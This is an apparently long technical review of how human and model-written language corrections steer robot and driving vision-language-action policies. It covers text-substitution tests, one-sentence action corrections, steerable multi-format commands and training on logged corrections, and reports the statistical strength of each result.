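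On the 300 hardest clips, TRUST reduced the collision rate from 15.33% to 10.67%, or from 46 clips to 32. Over all 888 clips, the reduction was smaller, from 16.22% to 15.32%, and could be due to chance. On the hard clips, the model also wrote more than twice as many statements about braking, and the total slowing that followed them almost tripled. This extra caution could prevent some collisions even if many of the statements were wrong, so the collision figures alone don't establish that the car followed its reasoning correctly in each scene.

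Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *VLADriveBench*. They replaced the model's text in a driving simulator and kept everything else the same. To check the method, they put each model's own text through the same procedure, which produced exactly zero difference in all 24 experiments.

On an empty road, text about a pedestrian shortened the distance that Alpamayo 1.5 planned to cover in the next two seconds by 0.35 metres on average. Text about a car shortened it by 0.39 metres, and text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. The effects of braking text built up over time, and after 5.9 seconds with repeated text about a car, the vehicle was 20.1 metres behind where it would otherwise have been.

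The trial most like a human correction took place on a suburban road. Alpamayo 1.5 failed to finish the route in all four attempts because it kept getting stuck and writing about speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced this text with reasoning that called for acceleration, the model finished the route every time.

They obtained a very different result with ORION, another driving model. ORION's text matched its actions more consistently than Alpamayo's did, so an observer would probably trust ORION's reasoning more. But ORION shortened its planned path by 0.437 metres when they inserted a text that had accompanied braking, and by 0.429 metres when they inserted the same words in random order. A string consisting only of the word "depicts" had almost twice the effect, and a text that called for acceleration made ORION brake.

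ORION's actions therefore depend on its text, but not on what the text means. The two usually agree because both respond to the same images. An experiment that only replaced the text with noise could have made ORION appear to follow its reasoning, because its movements changed.

Even in Alpamayo 1.5, the images could override the text. Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text saying that the road was clear. Without the false text, the car stopped for every obstacle. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it never hit a stopped car that filled the lane. Helpful corrections presumably have the same limit and may fail when the robot has misread something that dominates its view.

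These effects are likely overestimates. Alpamayo learned from real driving footage, so the simulator's images were unfamiliar and may have made it rely on the text more than usual. ORION's training data came from the same simulator, so its results don't have this problem.

### When edited text gives the policy something to use

The two sets of results for DeepThinkVLA may be compatible, although this is an inference, since neither team ran the other's test. A chain can improve an action only if it supplies information that the policy lacks. In terms of uncertainty, the most a chain r can contribute towards the right action a* is

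H(a* | o, g) − H(a* | o, g, r)

where o is the observation and g is the instruction, as before. When Trinh and colleagues gave the robot a wrong instruction on LIBERO-Goal, the images left ten possible tasks and only the inserted chain still named the right one. The chain could therefore contribute a great deal. In the tests by Karnik and colleagues, the instruction already named the goal and the cameras showed the gripper. A corrected statement that the robot isn't holding the cream cheese would have added little to what the policy could see.

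The kinds of corrections TRUST made also fit this account. In Trinh and colleagues' tests, object names were the only part of the reasoning text that DeepThinkVLA clearly used. But in Karnik and colleagues' evaluation, DeepThinkVLA already identified objects correctly 94.4% of the time, and TRUST did not improve on that. TRUST's large gains were in claims about the grasp and the next action, so even a policy that followed every object name in its reasoning would have gained almost nothing from the corrections.

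The two studies still differ on what happens when the instruction is correct but the reasoning names the wrong objects. Wrong object names lowered performance by 20.8 points in one study, but misidentified objects had no such effect in Karnik and colleagues' study. A difference in checkpoints probably doesn't explain this, because both teams describe their policy as the version trained with reinforcement learning. The choice of tasks explains more. The 20.8-point drop comes from the Goal suite, which depends most on language, and only about a quarter of the episodes in Karnik and colleagues' main evaluation were Goal tasks.

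In Trinh and colleagues' study, swapping object names lowered performance by 8.3 points across all 40 LIBERO tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 12.2. Karnik and colleagues' interval for misidentified objects runs from a 5-point loss to a 7-point gain. The two intervals overlap slightly, so the studies disagree much less than their headline results suggest. Trinh and colleagues also edited more thoroughly, replacing every object name in every chain, while Karnik and colleagues changed only claims about an object's identity and left chains without such claims unedited.

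Repeating the substitution experiment on LIBERO-Goal with a wrong instruction would be a fairly easy way to test this account. If correct reasoning then did far better than gibberish, redundancy would explain the earlier lack of difference. If it didn't, the two studies would conflict after all.

The information in a correction has to be missing from what the policy extracts from the image, which can happen even when the camera shows the relevant objects. For example, a policy may fail to recognise a screwdriver that is in view. This could explain the ECoT experiment, where rewriting the chain raised success from 32% to 80% even though the instructions were correct and the objects were visible. ECoT was failing at its tasks when people interrupted it, so it may well have lacked the information they gave. DeepThinkVLA's text about its grasp was often false, but the policy succeeded anyway,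 which suggests that the part of the computation that produces its movements had extracted the correct information from the images.

Training probably affects how much a policy relies on its text. Vision-language models wrote DeepThinkVLA's training chains, largely by describing what was visible. Such text adds little to the image, so the policy could learn to predict actions without relying on the text. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) instead ties each chain to an explicit driving decision that matches the recorded path, and includes only the causes of that decision. A car approaching a junction might reasonably slow down or keep going, and the training text states which it did. RT-H's language motions also specify the action, because a program computed them from the robot's movement.

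This can't be the whole explanation, because Alpamayo 1.5 responded to edited text three to five times as strongly as Alpamayo R1, an earlier model in the family. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement between the text and the action. Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger vision-language model and more training data, so the effect of the reward is uncertain. DeepThinkVLA was also trained with reinforcement learning, but its reward didn't depend on whether the arm did what its chain of thought described.

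## Which failures can words not fix?

The most direct way to find out which failures words can't fix is to have a person choose every command and see which failures remain. If a failure disappears, the robot had the skills it needed but was choosing the wrong commands. If it remains, either the low-level policy couldn't carry out the commands, or no command it understood described the necessary movement.

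### A person in charge of every command

RT-H, Hi Robot and YAY Robot were all tested this way. RT-H became nearly perfect when a person chose its language motions, so almost all of its failures came from the motions it had chosen itself. When an expert chose Hi Robot's subtasks, it made up less than half of its missing progress, so more of the shortfall came from carrying out subtasks than from choosing them. YAY Robot had the worst results with human help, still failing at least half of its bag-packing trials when a person corrected it.

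Shi and colleagues call YAY Robot's performance under live correction "far from perfect" and blame the low-level policy. They argue this partly because people did not do much better than a high-level policy trained further on their corrections, so choosing better commands would gain little. The operators could also ask for small adjustments, so a lack of dexterity is a more likely explanation than a lack of suitable commands.

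The tasks differed too much for these ceilings to rank the three systems. Squeezing a sponge into a small plastic bag is harder than moving a bowl, and Hi Robot's score gives credit for partly finished tasks. The corrections a person could make also differed. RT-H's operator could correct poor aim with a few extra motions, whereas someone who can only name whole steps must accept whatever grasp the robot attempts. A ceiling therefore depends on the commands a policy accepts as well as on its motor skills.

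### When a point works but a name doesn't

*Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* tests how much more commands can correct when a robot is trained on a wider range of them. The researchers trained a single low-level policy, which they call a Steerable Policy, on six kinds of command.

| Kind of command | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | "put the carrot in the pot" |
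| Subtask | "reach for the carrot" |
| Atomic motion | "move left" |
| Gripper trace | "move from [130, 75] to [104, 36]" |
| Point | "pick up the object at [136, 87]" |
| Combination | "move left to the carrot at [104, 36]" |

Coordinates give a position in the camera image, on a scale from 0 to 255 in each direction. A trace lists positions for the gripper to pass through, and a point marks the location of something relevant, such as an object to grasp.

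The researchers recorded no new demonstrations for this. They started from the Bridge data that ECoT had also used, which came with about 38,000 task labels, and generated the other commands automatically:

1. A program derives phrases such as "move left" from the robot's recorded movements, much as RT-H's labelling program does.
2. Molmo, a vision-language model, lists up to four objects in the scene and locates them in the first image. SAM 2, a model that tracks objects in video, follows them from there.
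3. A small detector finds the gripper in every image. It learned to do so from 100 images that the researchers had marked by hand.
4. Google's Gemini 2.0 receives the task, the motions and the list of objects, and divides the demonstration into subtasks.
5. Gemini then restates each subtask as several commands of different kinds, filling in the coordinates.

This produced 206,000 subtasks and nearly 2 million commands. In training, each image comes with one command drawn at random from those that fit that moment of the demonstration. The policy thus learns to make the same movement whether the command uses a name, a direction or a pair of coordinates.

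A person then took over choosing the commands. They could issue a new one at most once every two seconds, so they couldn't steer the arm almost continuously, and they could click on the camera image to enter coordinates. When they could use all six kinds of command, the robot succeeded in nearly 100% of trials, including tasks with unfamiliar objects and unusual positions. When they were limited to one kind, none was best everywhere, but each worked better than the task label alone. The policy's weights were the same throughout, so some failures that looked like missing skills happened because the commands didn't elicit skills the policy already had.

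Points and traces worked best for objects whose names don't appear in the Bridge data. In one run, Gemini 3.0 used subtasks alone to direct the policy to put a screw on a plate. It issued "grasp the screw" four times, and the robot picked up a corn cob twice and then a mushroom twice. Gemini identified the mistake every time, but it could only tell the robot to let go and then issue the same command again. A Steerable Policy can pick up the object at a given position without knowing its name. On this task, average progress was 30% with subtasks alone and 80% when Gemini could also use other kinds of command.

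Atomic motions were the best choice for tasks that involved left and right, and the best overall when the person could use only one kind of command. As with RT-H, the policy interprets them in context. When told to "move left" with an empty gripper, it usually moves left and down towards an object. If it is already holding something, it may move left and up towards a container. This helps a person who can speak only every two seconds, but when two objects are on the same side, the policy may reach for the wrong one. Task and subtask names were not the best choice in any category, but they were reliable for familiar objects.

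The benefit also appeared when Gemini was in charge instead of a person. Across ten multi-step tasks, average progress was 64% when Gemini could issue only subtasks and 84% when it could use every kind of command except traces, which it drew poorly. That difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

A separate test paired the Steerable Policy with a high-level policy trained to write a short rationale and then a command. The pair succeeded in 84.6% of trials, compared with 50.5% for OpenVLA and 77.5% for ECoT. The lead over OpenVLA is convincing, but the lead over ECoT could be chance. A second Steerable Policy, built from π0.5 (a successor of π0), reached 83.7%, compared with 61.3% for π0.5 trained on the ordinary labels. The wider range of commands therefore helped two quite different VLAs.

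### Errors of aim and errors of target

In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) ran OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, both trained on 40 LIBERO tasks, on 90 other LIBERO tasks without changing their weights. One annotator watched the failures and assigned each failing instruction to one of four categories.

| Kind of failure | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | 47% | 50% | Asked for "the middle bowl", the robot takes the one in the middle of the image, not the middle of the row |
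| Perception failure | 25% | 22% | Asked for the milk, it takes a can |
| Execution misalignment | 23% | 22% | It reaches the right object, but its grasp is too shallow |
| Multi-step planning | 5% | 7% | It completes the first step and abandons the second |

The percentages are of instructions that failed at least once, not of individual attempts. The two policies have similar failure profiles despite their different designs, perhaps partly because they trained on the same tasks. Only one annotator sorted the failures, so it is unclear how consistently other people would sort them.

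Kwon and colleagues then built CorrectVLA, which uses one sentence to correct a frozen policy. A person watches a failed attempt and writes something like "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model, GPT-5 mini, converts each part of the sentence into a direction, a size and a time window. A program then adds a small push δ to the policy's own action at each moment t in that window:

a′_t = a_t + δ_t

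The word "more", for instance, means 50% to 80% of the largest step the controller allows. The push builds up from zero and fades out within the window, after which the policy continues by itself.

CorrectVLA adjusts the robot's actions rather than any intermediate text. The policy never receives the sentence, so the method can work even on a VLA that ignores changes in wording. But a push to the actions can't specify a different target, such as "the other bowl". Kwon and colleagues therefore treat only execution misalignment as correctable, which accounts for less than a quarter of the failing instructions for either policy.

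That figure doesn't measure the share of failures that words in general could fix. A command containing the milk's coordinates might resolve the perception failure listed in the table, and a user could explain to a high-level policy such as Hi Robot's which bowl they meant. Both fixes depend on the policy understanding the new text.

In simulation, Kwon and colleagues wrote one sentence per task for π0.5 and replayed the resulting push on every failed attempt at that task. This rescued 65 of 139 failures (47%) on the familiar tasks, raising overall success from 93.1% to 96.3%, and 33 of 328 (10%) on the new ones, raising it from 27.1% to 34.4%. There was no comparison with simply running the policy again, so some of these attempts might have succeeded on a second try anyway. The push worked best when a task failed in the same way each time. It rescued nine of ten failures to put a bowl in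 the top drawer, but did worst on closing the drawer, where the failures varied.

### Corrections that break a working attempt

The simulated results apply to attempts that had already failed. Kwon and colleagues also replayed one correction on all 50 attempts to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. It rescued five of the nine failures but broke eight of the 41 successes, so the success rate fell from 82% to 76%. They write the change in success as

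Δ = p · ρ − (1 − p) · β

where p is the original failure rate, ρ is the share of failures that the correction rescues, and β is the share of successes that it breaks. For the microwave, this gives 0.18 × 5/9 − 0.82 × 8/41 = 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06.

The more reliable a robot is, the more easily a routine correction can make it worse. If the robot fails 18% of the time, the correction has to rescue failures at more than 4.6 times the rate at which it breaks successes to avoid doing net harm. At a 50% failure rate, the two rates only have to be equal. Someone correcting the robot live can avoid much of this harm by staying silent while an attempt is going well.

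Kwon and colleagues moved the base of a real robot arm, after which π0.5 missed most of its grasps. They applied the corrections to every trial of each failing run, so the results would include any successes that the corrections turned into failures. One sentence per failing run, which took 40 to 80 seconds to write, raised success from 10 of 30 trials to all 30 in each of two conditions with familiar objects, and from 2 of 30 to 24 of 30 with a new object. These conditions were close to ideal for a fixed correction, because the misses were similar within each run and few trials had been succeeding without it.

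Text can do similar harm. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) searched for wordings that make a frozen VLA more successful and measured when new wordings made it worse. The right wording can be hard to guess. On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in 17 of 30 trials when told to put a green cube in the blue basket and a red cube in the orange basket, but in only two when told to put both cubes away "in similar color baskets".

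Jeong and colleagues define the language improvement of a series of commands as

Δ(ℓ) = E[r | ℓ] − E[r | ℓ_task]

r is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, so E[r] is the success rate. ℓ is the series of commands the VLA receives during the attempt, and ℓ_task is the original instruction, repeated throughout. If the robot succeeds in 80% of attempts with the commands and 60% with the original instruction, the improvement is 0.2. A negative value means the robot would have done better with the original instruction.

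To start the search, a vision-language model describes, step by step, what the robot is doing in recorded videos. A language model then rewrites the whole series of steps in 16 ways, for example by changing the verbs or the names of objects. In simulation, the VLA attempts the task 25 times with each version, then another 75 times with each of the best eight. This takes 1,000 attempts per task, compared with 320 on the real arm, where each version gets fewer attempts. Jeong and colleagues then train a small vision-language model on the best versions. It takes the current images as input and writes a new command each time the VLA plans its next movements. Using these commands, the robot sorted the cubes in 28 of 30 trials under the original instruction and 18 of 30 under the reworded one.

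The clearest evidence that commands can do harm comes from an earlier stage of this training, when the small model had learned only to describe the steps and Jeong and colleagues had not yet tested which wordings worked. In simulated scenes with unfamiliar distracting objects, its commands lowered the robot's success rate from 89.8% to 81.2%, a drop too large to be chance with about 2,500 attempts per condition. The descriptions were modelled on what the robot does when it succeeds, so even a sensible command can make things worse. Corrections from people may have a different effect, since people usually speak only when something is going wrong, whereas this model issued commands throughout.

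Even after the search, steering in every simulated episode succeeded 70.9% of the time, compared with about 70.0% for the original instructions, because gains in some situations almost cancelled out losses in others. Jeong and colleagues therefore trained a second network to use the first camera images and the instruction to predict how much steering would help. If the predicted improvement is too low, the VLA receives the original instruction.

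To choose the cut-off, they collected situations that neither network had trained on and kept those in which steering had lowered success. They then set the cut-off high enough that no more than about 10% of these cases would pass. This is a form of conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to set limits on error rates.

| Rule for steering in simulation | Harmful cases in which it steered | Overall success |
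|---|---|---|
| Always steer | 100% | 70.9% |
| Steer if the predicted improvement is zero or more | 38.9% | 75.0% |
| Steer only above the calibrated cut-off | 9.3% | 76.0% |

Most of the gain came from letting the system refuse at all, and the stricter cut-off added only one point. With that cut-off, the system also passed up about a third of the cases in which steering would have helped. The 10% limit is guaranteed only if new situations resemble those used to set the cut-off, so it may not hold in a very different kitchen.

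One of the real tasks, placing a bowl on a microwave and closing its door, shows how refusal is meant to work. With a reworded instruction, steering lowered the number of successes from 20 to 14 out of 30 trials, while the calibrated version succeeded in 21. These differences could be due to chance, but they match the pattern in the much larger simulation.

### What makes a failure correctable

A correction can succeed only if the robot already has the skill to finish the task, and a robot may have a skill in one situation but not in another. Before Kwon and colleagues moved the robot's base, π0.5 scored 92.5% at folding a shirt. Afterwards, it completed at most one step and failed every trial, with or without a correction. A single push could fix a grasp that missed by a constant distance, but not a long series of movements that had all stopped working.

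A lack of variety in the training data also limits what words can fix. The Steerable Policy researchers say that their method can't easily be applied to LIBERO, because its demonstrations show little more than one way of doing each task, from nearly the same starting position. Relabelling them only gives the policy more descriptions of the same few movements.

Words that describe the right next step may also fail to select the right skill. A Steerable Policy that has just put an object in place sometimes picks it up again when given the correct next command. It may need a command to move away without grasping anything, which is not an obvious instruction to give. Rewording the reasoning may not help at all with a policy such as DeepThinkVLA, whose movements often did not follow edits to its reasoning.

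One successful command is enough to show that a robot has a skill, but if every command tried fails, the robot might lack the skill or nobody might have found the right command. Jeong and colleagues tested 13 new combinations of familiar tasks, and on seven of them, including putting a wine bottle in the bottom drawer and closing it, neither the VLA nor their steering ever succeeded. They had not searched for wordings for these combinations, so the result doesn't rule out a wording that works.

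Finally, the remark has to come in time. CorrectVLA's push for the microwave task lasted from 2.6 to 2.8 seconds into the attempt. A person could hardly notice the error, speak and have the robot respond within a fifth of a second. Whoever wrote this correction could do so only because they had seen an earlier attempt fail and could expect the next one to fail the same way.

Live corrections can be slower when the robot can try again. The person guiding the Steerable Policy had to wait two seconds between commands and still achieved nearly perfect results, probably because a missed grasp usually leaves the object on the table. Two seconds would be too long if YAY Robot were about to spill a scoop of nuts.

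The right command can also change during an attempt. In one of Jeong and colleagues' trials, a person took a green cube back out of the blue basket. With only the original instruction, the VLA picked the cube up again but put it in the orange basket. The steering model responded to the new images with "Put the green block in the blue bin", and the robot did so. This model took about 0.2 seconds to write each command, probably less time than a person would need to notice the problem and start speaking.

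## Does training on corrections improve the robot when nobody is helping?

A live correction doesn't change the robot's weights, so RT-H and YAY Robot saved people's corrections and trained the high-level policy on them. Both robots then did better on their own. RT-H's success rate rose from 40% to 63%, and YAY Robot gained 15 to 45 percentage points at each stage of its tasks. Some of these gains are too large to be luck, but others could be. Both papers tested their robots only on tasks that people had corrected.

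### Training data without motor actions

An item of correction data pairs what the robot saw, o, with what the person said, z′. It needs no motor action, because training assumes that the low-level policy can already carry out z′ and that the mistake lay in the choice of text. Training makes the high-level policy more likely to output the person's words in similar situations. Both teams mixed the corrections with the original data, which amounts to minimising

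L = −Σ_D log π_h(z | o, g) − w · Σ_D_corr log π_h(z′ | o, g)

Here D is the original data, D_corr is the correction data, and w is the weight of a correction relative to an ordinary example. YAY Robot's high-level policy receives no overall goal g. Each term is large when the policy gives the recorded text a low probability. For example, the penalty is 2.3 if the policy gives the person's command a probability of 10%, and 0.1 if it gives 90%.

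Shi and colleagues compare this to human-gated DAgger, a version of DAgger in which a person watches and steps in only when they see a need. The system records labels only when the person steps in, which is much less work than labelling every state but leaves the rest of the robot's behavior unlabelled. A policy trained on corrections alone would have many examples of "move to the left" and few of ordinary commands such as "pick up the sponge", which the robot needs most of the time and which the original data supplies.

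People also react late. By the time someone says "move to the left", the gripper may have been off course for a second or more. YAY Robot therefore also trains on the 2 seconds before each intervention. If those moments carry the same label as the intervention, the high-level policy can learn to issue the correction when the problem begins, before a person would have noticed it. But this may also attach the correction to moments when nothing had gone wrong yet.

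Shi and colleagues repeat the process in rounds:

π_H^(n+1) = Post-Training(π_H^(n), D ∪ D_corr^(1) ∪ … ∪ D_corr^(n))

In round n, people correct the robot while it runs the current high-level policy, π_H^(n). The next version of the policy is trained on these corrections, D_corr^(n), along with the original data and the corrections from all earlier rounds. Each round can address mistakes that remained after the previous round or that its training introduced. The low-level policy stays frozen throughout.

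### RT-H after 240 corrected episodes

Belkhale and colleagues corrected RT-H's language motions on its eight test tasks and collected 30 successful episodes per task, or 240 in total. They discarded episodes that failed despite the corrections. This removed many corrections that the low-level policy couldn't carry out, since those would often have led to failure.

They trained only the high-level pass on the corrections. But both passes share one set of weights, so this could also have changed how the robot moves. To prevent that, they kept training both passes on the original demonstrations:

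| Training samples | Share |
|---|---|
| PaLI-X's original image-and-text data | 50% |
| Demonstrations, for predicting language motions | 23% |
| Demonstrations, for predicting actions | 23% |
| Corrections, for predicting language motions | 4% |

The demonstration data is about 300 times as large as the correction data. At these shares, training uses each correction about 300 × 4/23 ≈ 52 times as often as each demonstration example, so w is about 50.

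Without help, the retrained RT-H succeeded in 63% of its 80 trials. It reached at least 60% on both opening and closing the pistachio jar, where every method had previously done badly, so these two tasks probably account for much of the improvement. RT-H had been nearly perfect when a person corrected it live, so training closed a little under two-fifths of the gap between its performance with and without help.

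This is a lot of improvement from 30 episodes per task, and RT-H's other predictions suggest why it was possible. Belkhale and colleagues looked at the three language motions that RT-H considered most likely at various moments in recorded demonstrations. Sometimes these were close variants, such as "move arm forward" and "move arm down and forward". In other cases they differed as much as "move arm left" and "close gripper", yet each was reasonable in that scene. The motion that a person would choose may therefore already be among RT-H's likely options. Suppose RT-H gives "close gripper" a probability of 45% and "move arm forward" 40%. A small shift is then enough to change what the robot does. (These numbers are invented.)

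### How correct corrections made one task worse

The same sensitivity can also hurt performance. RT-H got worse at one of the eight tasks, placing an oatmeal packet in a bowl. It usually grasped the packet, but then kept predicting "close gripper" and never lifted it. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that the correction data contained slightly too many instances of "close gripper".

Such a bias can arise even if every correction was right. Someone who sees the gripper hovering around the packet tells the robot to close the gripper. Once the robot has a grip, the person may stop correcting, because the robot usually lifts the packet by itself. The correction data then contains many images of the gripper at the packet labeled "close gripper", but few or none labeled "move arm up". The original demonstrations show the lift, but each correction counts about 50 times as much as one of their examples.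 The camera images just before and just after a grasp also look alike. Even before this training, RT-H had occasionally become stuck after closing its gripper.

Discarding failed episodes doesn't help with this, because the problem is which moments the data covers, not the labels. Belkhale and colleagues suggest adding "move arm up" as a follow-up correction or running another round, which should expose the problem quickly, since a person would see the robot waiting with the packet in its gripper and tell it to lift. The text also made the fault easy to diagnose. A policy that outputs only motor actions would have stopped in the same place, with no text to show that it was still trying to close its gripper.

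### Training on the movements as well

During a correction, the robot also records the movements it makes in response. Belkhale and colleagues trained another version of RT-H on both the corrected language motions and these movements. It scored 9 points higher than the original RT-H, while the version trained on the corrected language motions alone scored 23 points higher.

They attribute the difference to RT-H's own low-level pass, which produced the movements from the phrase the person supplied. It may have produced them badly, but training still treats them as examples to copy. When closing the pistachio jar, for example, RT-H sometimes made very small movements after grasping the lid in the corrected episodes. The version trained on those movements began to output actions close to zero at that point, and it improved less on this task than the version trained only on words.

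The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is modest. The two versions differed by 11 successes in 80 trials, which could be chance, and the stalled jar lid is only one task. The explanation still supports training on the words alone when the phrase is right but the movement that followed it is only good enough. It isn't a general objection to learning from a robot's own movements, since *CoachSI* (2026) trains a policy on successful movements that the policy made under a coach's commands.

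### Did teleoperated corrections get a fair test?

Belkhale and colleagues also collected 30 successful episodes per task in which a person corrected RT-2 by teleoperation with virtual-reality equipment. They trained RT-2 on these episodes using Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), an established method for learning from people who take over a robot's controls. IWR copies the person's actions by ordinary imitation learning but gives them extra weight, so that the much larger original dataset doesn't dominate training. The formula above still applies, with motor actions in place of the text. The weight was about 50, as for RT-H.

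RT-2's success rate fell from 25% to 13% after training on teleoperated corrections. Belkhale and colleagues suggest that 30 episodes per task and a single round were too little for this kind of training. They also suspect that teleoperated movements differ too much from those in the original data. When someone corrects RT-H's language motions instead, its own low-level pass still produces the movements.

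The paper's introduction gives RT-H a 50% advantage over IWR, based on final success rates, but only part of that gap comes from learning from words. RT-H was already 15 points ahead of RT-2 before any corrections. It then gained about 23 points, while RT-2 lost about 12. Belkhale and colleagues acknowledge the different starting points and compare the changes in success rate instead. This is fairer, but the two policies still differed in other ways. RT-2 failed more often and in different ways, so 30 episodes had to cover a wider range of mistakes.

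The larger problem is that the baseline lowered the robot's success by half. It probably wasn't working as intended, so its result is weak evidence of how useful teleoperated corrections can be. Giving unfamiliar movements 50 times the normal weight might be harmful, and a smaller weight or several rounds might have produced a gain.

Physical corrections have been very useful in other work. In *When, Where, and What to Correct*, Singh and Tokekar (2026) keep the original policy frozen and train a small module to adjust the policy's actions. People's corrections determine when the module becomes active and which directions of movement it explores, but the module learns the adjustments by trial and error. On three tasks requiring precision, a real robot's average success rate rose from 33.3% to 75.0%. The module doesn't copy the corrections, so this result is compatible with Belkhale and colleagues'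 suspicion that copying teleoperated movements was part of RT-2's problem. But it is evidence against concluding that robots generally learn poorly from physical corrections.

A cleaner experiment would start with RT-H in both conditions, with one group of people correcting it in words and another by teleoperation. RT-H's labelling program could turn the teleoperated movements into language motions, and the high-level pass could train on each set separately. If the two sets worked equally well, the advantage would come from learning from text, however people made the corrections. If the spoken or typed corrections worked better, the way people gave them would matter too.

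### YAY Robot begins to correct itself

After training on people's live corrections, YAY Robot's high-level policy began issuing corrections itself, which it had rarely done before. In bag packing, it would choose "open the gripper wider" before retrying a grasp, "rotate the right gripper clockwise" to get an object into the bag, or "wiggle" when something caught on the opening.

Plate cleaning shows the change most clearly. Before training on corrections, the robot mostly issued general cleaning commands and left parts of the plate untouched. Afterwards, a larger share of its commands specified an area, such as "clean the right" or "clean the bottom", and it wiped more of the plate. The low-level policy was the same before and after, so the wider coverage came from the different commands.

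The table shows the gains over the original robot, both when people corrected it live and when it worked alone after training. Each range covers the stages of a task.

| Task | Rounds | Correction segments | Gain with live correction | Gain alone, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag packing | 3 | 2,028 | 25–50 points | 20–45 points |
| Trail mix | 3 | 292 | 30–45 points | 15–20 points |
| Plate cleaning | 2 | 348 | 15–25 points | 15–25 points |

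The robot had never packed all three items by itself, but after training it did so in 20% to 45% of trials. It added all three trail mix ingredients in 35% to 40% of trials, up from 20%. If the plate-cleaning ranges cover only picking up the plate and sponge and removing the gummies, they imply final scores of 100% and 85%, respectively. A stage that started at 85% can't gain 25 points, so the other stage must have.

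For bag packing, Shi and colleagues also plot success after each round. It rose from round to round for one, two and three items, and approached the level the robot reached with live correction. This is evidence that the method doesn't depend on one lucky batch of corrections, but three rounds are too few to show whether further training would keep helping or eventually cause problems like RT-H's with the oatmeal.

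Shi and colleagues say that live correction did not do much better than the trained policy. That holds for bag packing and plate cleaning, but on trail mix, training captured only about half of the improvement from live correction. This may be partly because the trail mix policy had the fewest corrections to learn from. Timing may also have mattered, since a person can say "stop" as soon as the scoop begins to tilt, before the nuts spill. The high-level policy chooses a new command only every four seconds, so it can easily miss that moment.

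The corrections had only 4% to 11% as many segments as the original data, and Shi and colleagues' formula gives them no extra weight. But in bag packing, the 2,028 correction segments were concentrated on just 120 different commands, about 17 segments per command, and came from situations in which this robot had gone wrong.

A better balance between corrections and ordinary commands in the training data might also explain the gain. The original data already contained corrections that operators had marked with a foot pedal, but ordinary commands outnumbered them. Giving the marked segments more weight might have made the high-level policy issue corrections more often without anyone having to correct the robot again. Shi and colleagues' comparisons don't include this reweighting, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the better balance and how much from training on the robot's own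 failures.

### Which gains are too large to be chance?

Belkhale and colleagues use the Wilson interval to express the uncertainty in a success rate. For a share p of successes in n trials, the interval is

(p + k²/2n ± k · √(p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n²)) / (1 + k²/n)

with k = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The table applies it to RT-H, RT-2 and the last item in YAY Robot's bag-packing task. The numbers of successes follow from the published percentages.

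| Robot working alone | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-H before corrections | 32 of 80 | 40% | 30–51% |
| RT-H trained on words | 50 of 80 | 63% | 52–72% |
| RT-H trained on words and movements | 39 of 80 | 49% | 38–60% |
| RT-2 before corrections | 20 of 80 | 25% | 17–35% |
| RT-2 trained on teleoperated corrections | 10 of 80 | 13% | 7–22% |
| YAY Robot before corrections, 3 items | 0 of 20 | 0% | 0–16% |
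| YAY Robot after training, lowest possible | 4 of 20 | 20% | 8–42% |
| YAY Robot after training, highest possible | 9 of 20 | 45% | 26–66% |

Learning the words almost certainly helped RT-H on these tasks. The gain was 23 points, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 37, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger. The gain from training on words and movements could be chance, since its interval runs from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 23. RT-2's decline is of borderline statistical significance. But the gap between RT-H's improvement and RT-2's decline is about 35 points, with an interval from 16 to 54, so the two methods very likely had different effects in this experiment.

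YAY Robot's results are harder to interpret because each condition had only 20 trials. When success rates are near 50%, two conditions must differ by more than about 30 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The 45-point gain in bag packing exceeds that threshold. The gains of 15 to 20 points in trail mix amount to three or four extra successes at each stage, and none of them would be convincing alone. Neither would the three extra successes in picking up the plate and sponge. The threshold doesn't apply to the gummy score, which is an average share per trial rather than a count of successes.

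Combining results across tasks makes the evidence somewhat stronger. On the final stages of bag packing and trail mix together, successes rose from 4 in 40 trials to between 11 and 17. A rise to 11 would still be borderline evidence, while a rise to 17 would be very strong. Success also rose at all eight stages that Shi and colleagues measured. But the stages of a task come from the same 20 runs, and a robot that packs more first items has more chances to pack a second, so the eight increases are closer to three independent results, one per task.

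None of these intervals allows for differences between training runs. Training the same network again on the same corrections could produce a somewhat better or worse policy, and more trials of a single policy wouldn't reveal this.

### Larger and later systems

*π0.5* (2025) reports the largest related test. Its system, like RT-H, uses one model to write the next step and then produce the movement. To improve the steps the model writes, expert users directed the robot through household tasks one command at a time, and the robot's trained low-level policy carried out each command. The recorded commands became training data for the high-level policy, but made up only about 11% of its examples from mobile robots.

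The test took place in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. Each version used the same low-level policy, so any difference came from the high-level policy. The robot performed significantly worse when the high-level policy was trained without the experts' commands. When training included those commands, the robot did slightly better than when an expert chose its subtasks during the test, so a person's live commands are not always an upper limit on what a trained high-level policy can achieve.

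These recordings are demonstrations in language rather than corrections, because the expert chose every command, including those for steps that the robot would have chosen correctly by itself. The data includes the low-level policy's errors, such as a missed grasp, because that policy was moving the arms. But it doesn't include the situations that arise when the high-level policy gives a bad command, which human-gated DAgger is meant to collect. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a modest amount of human language can substantially improve a high-level policy, but it doesn't show that corrections are the best kind to collect.

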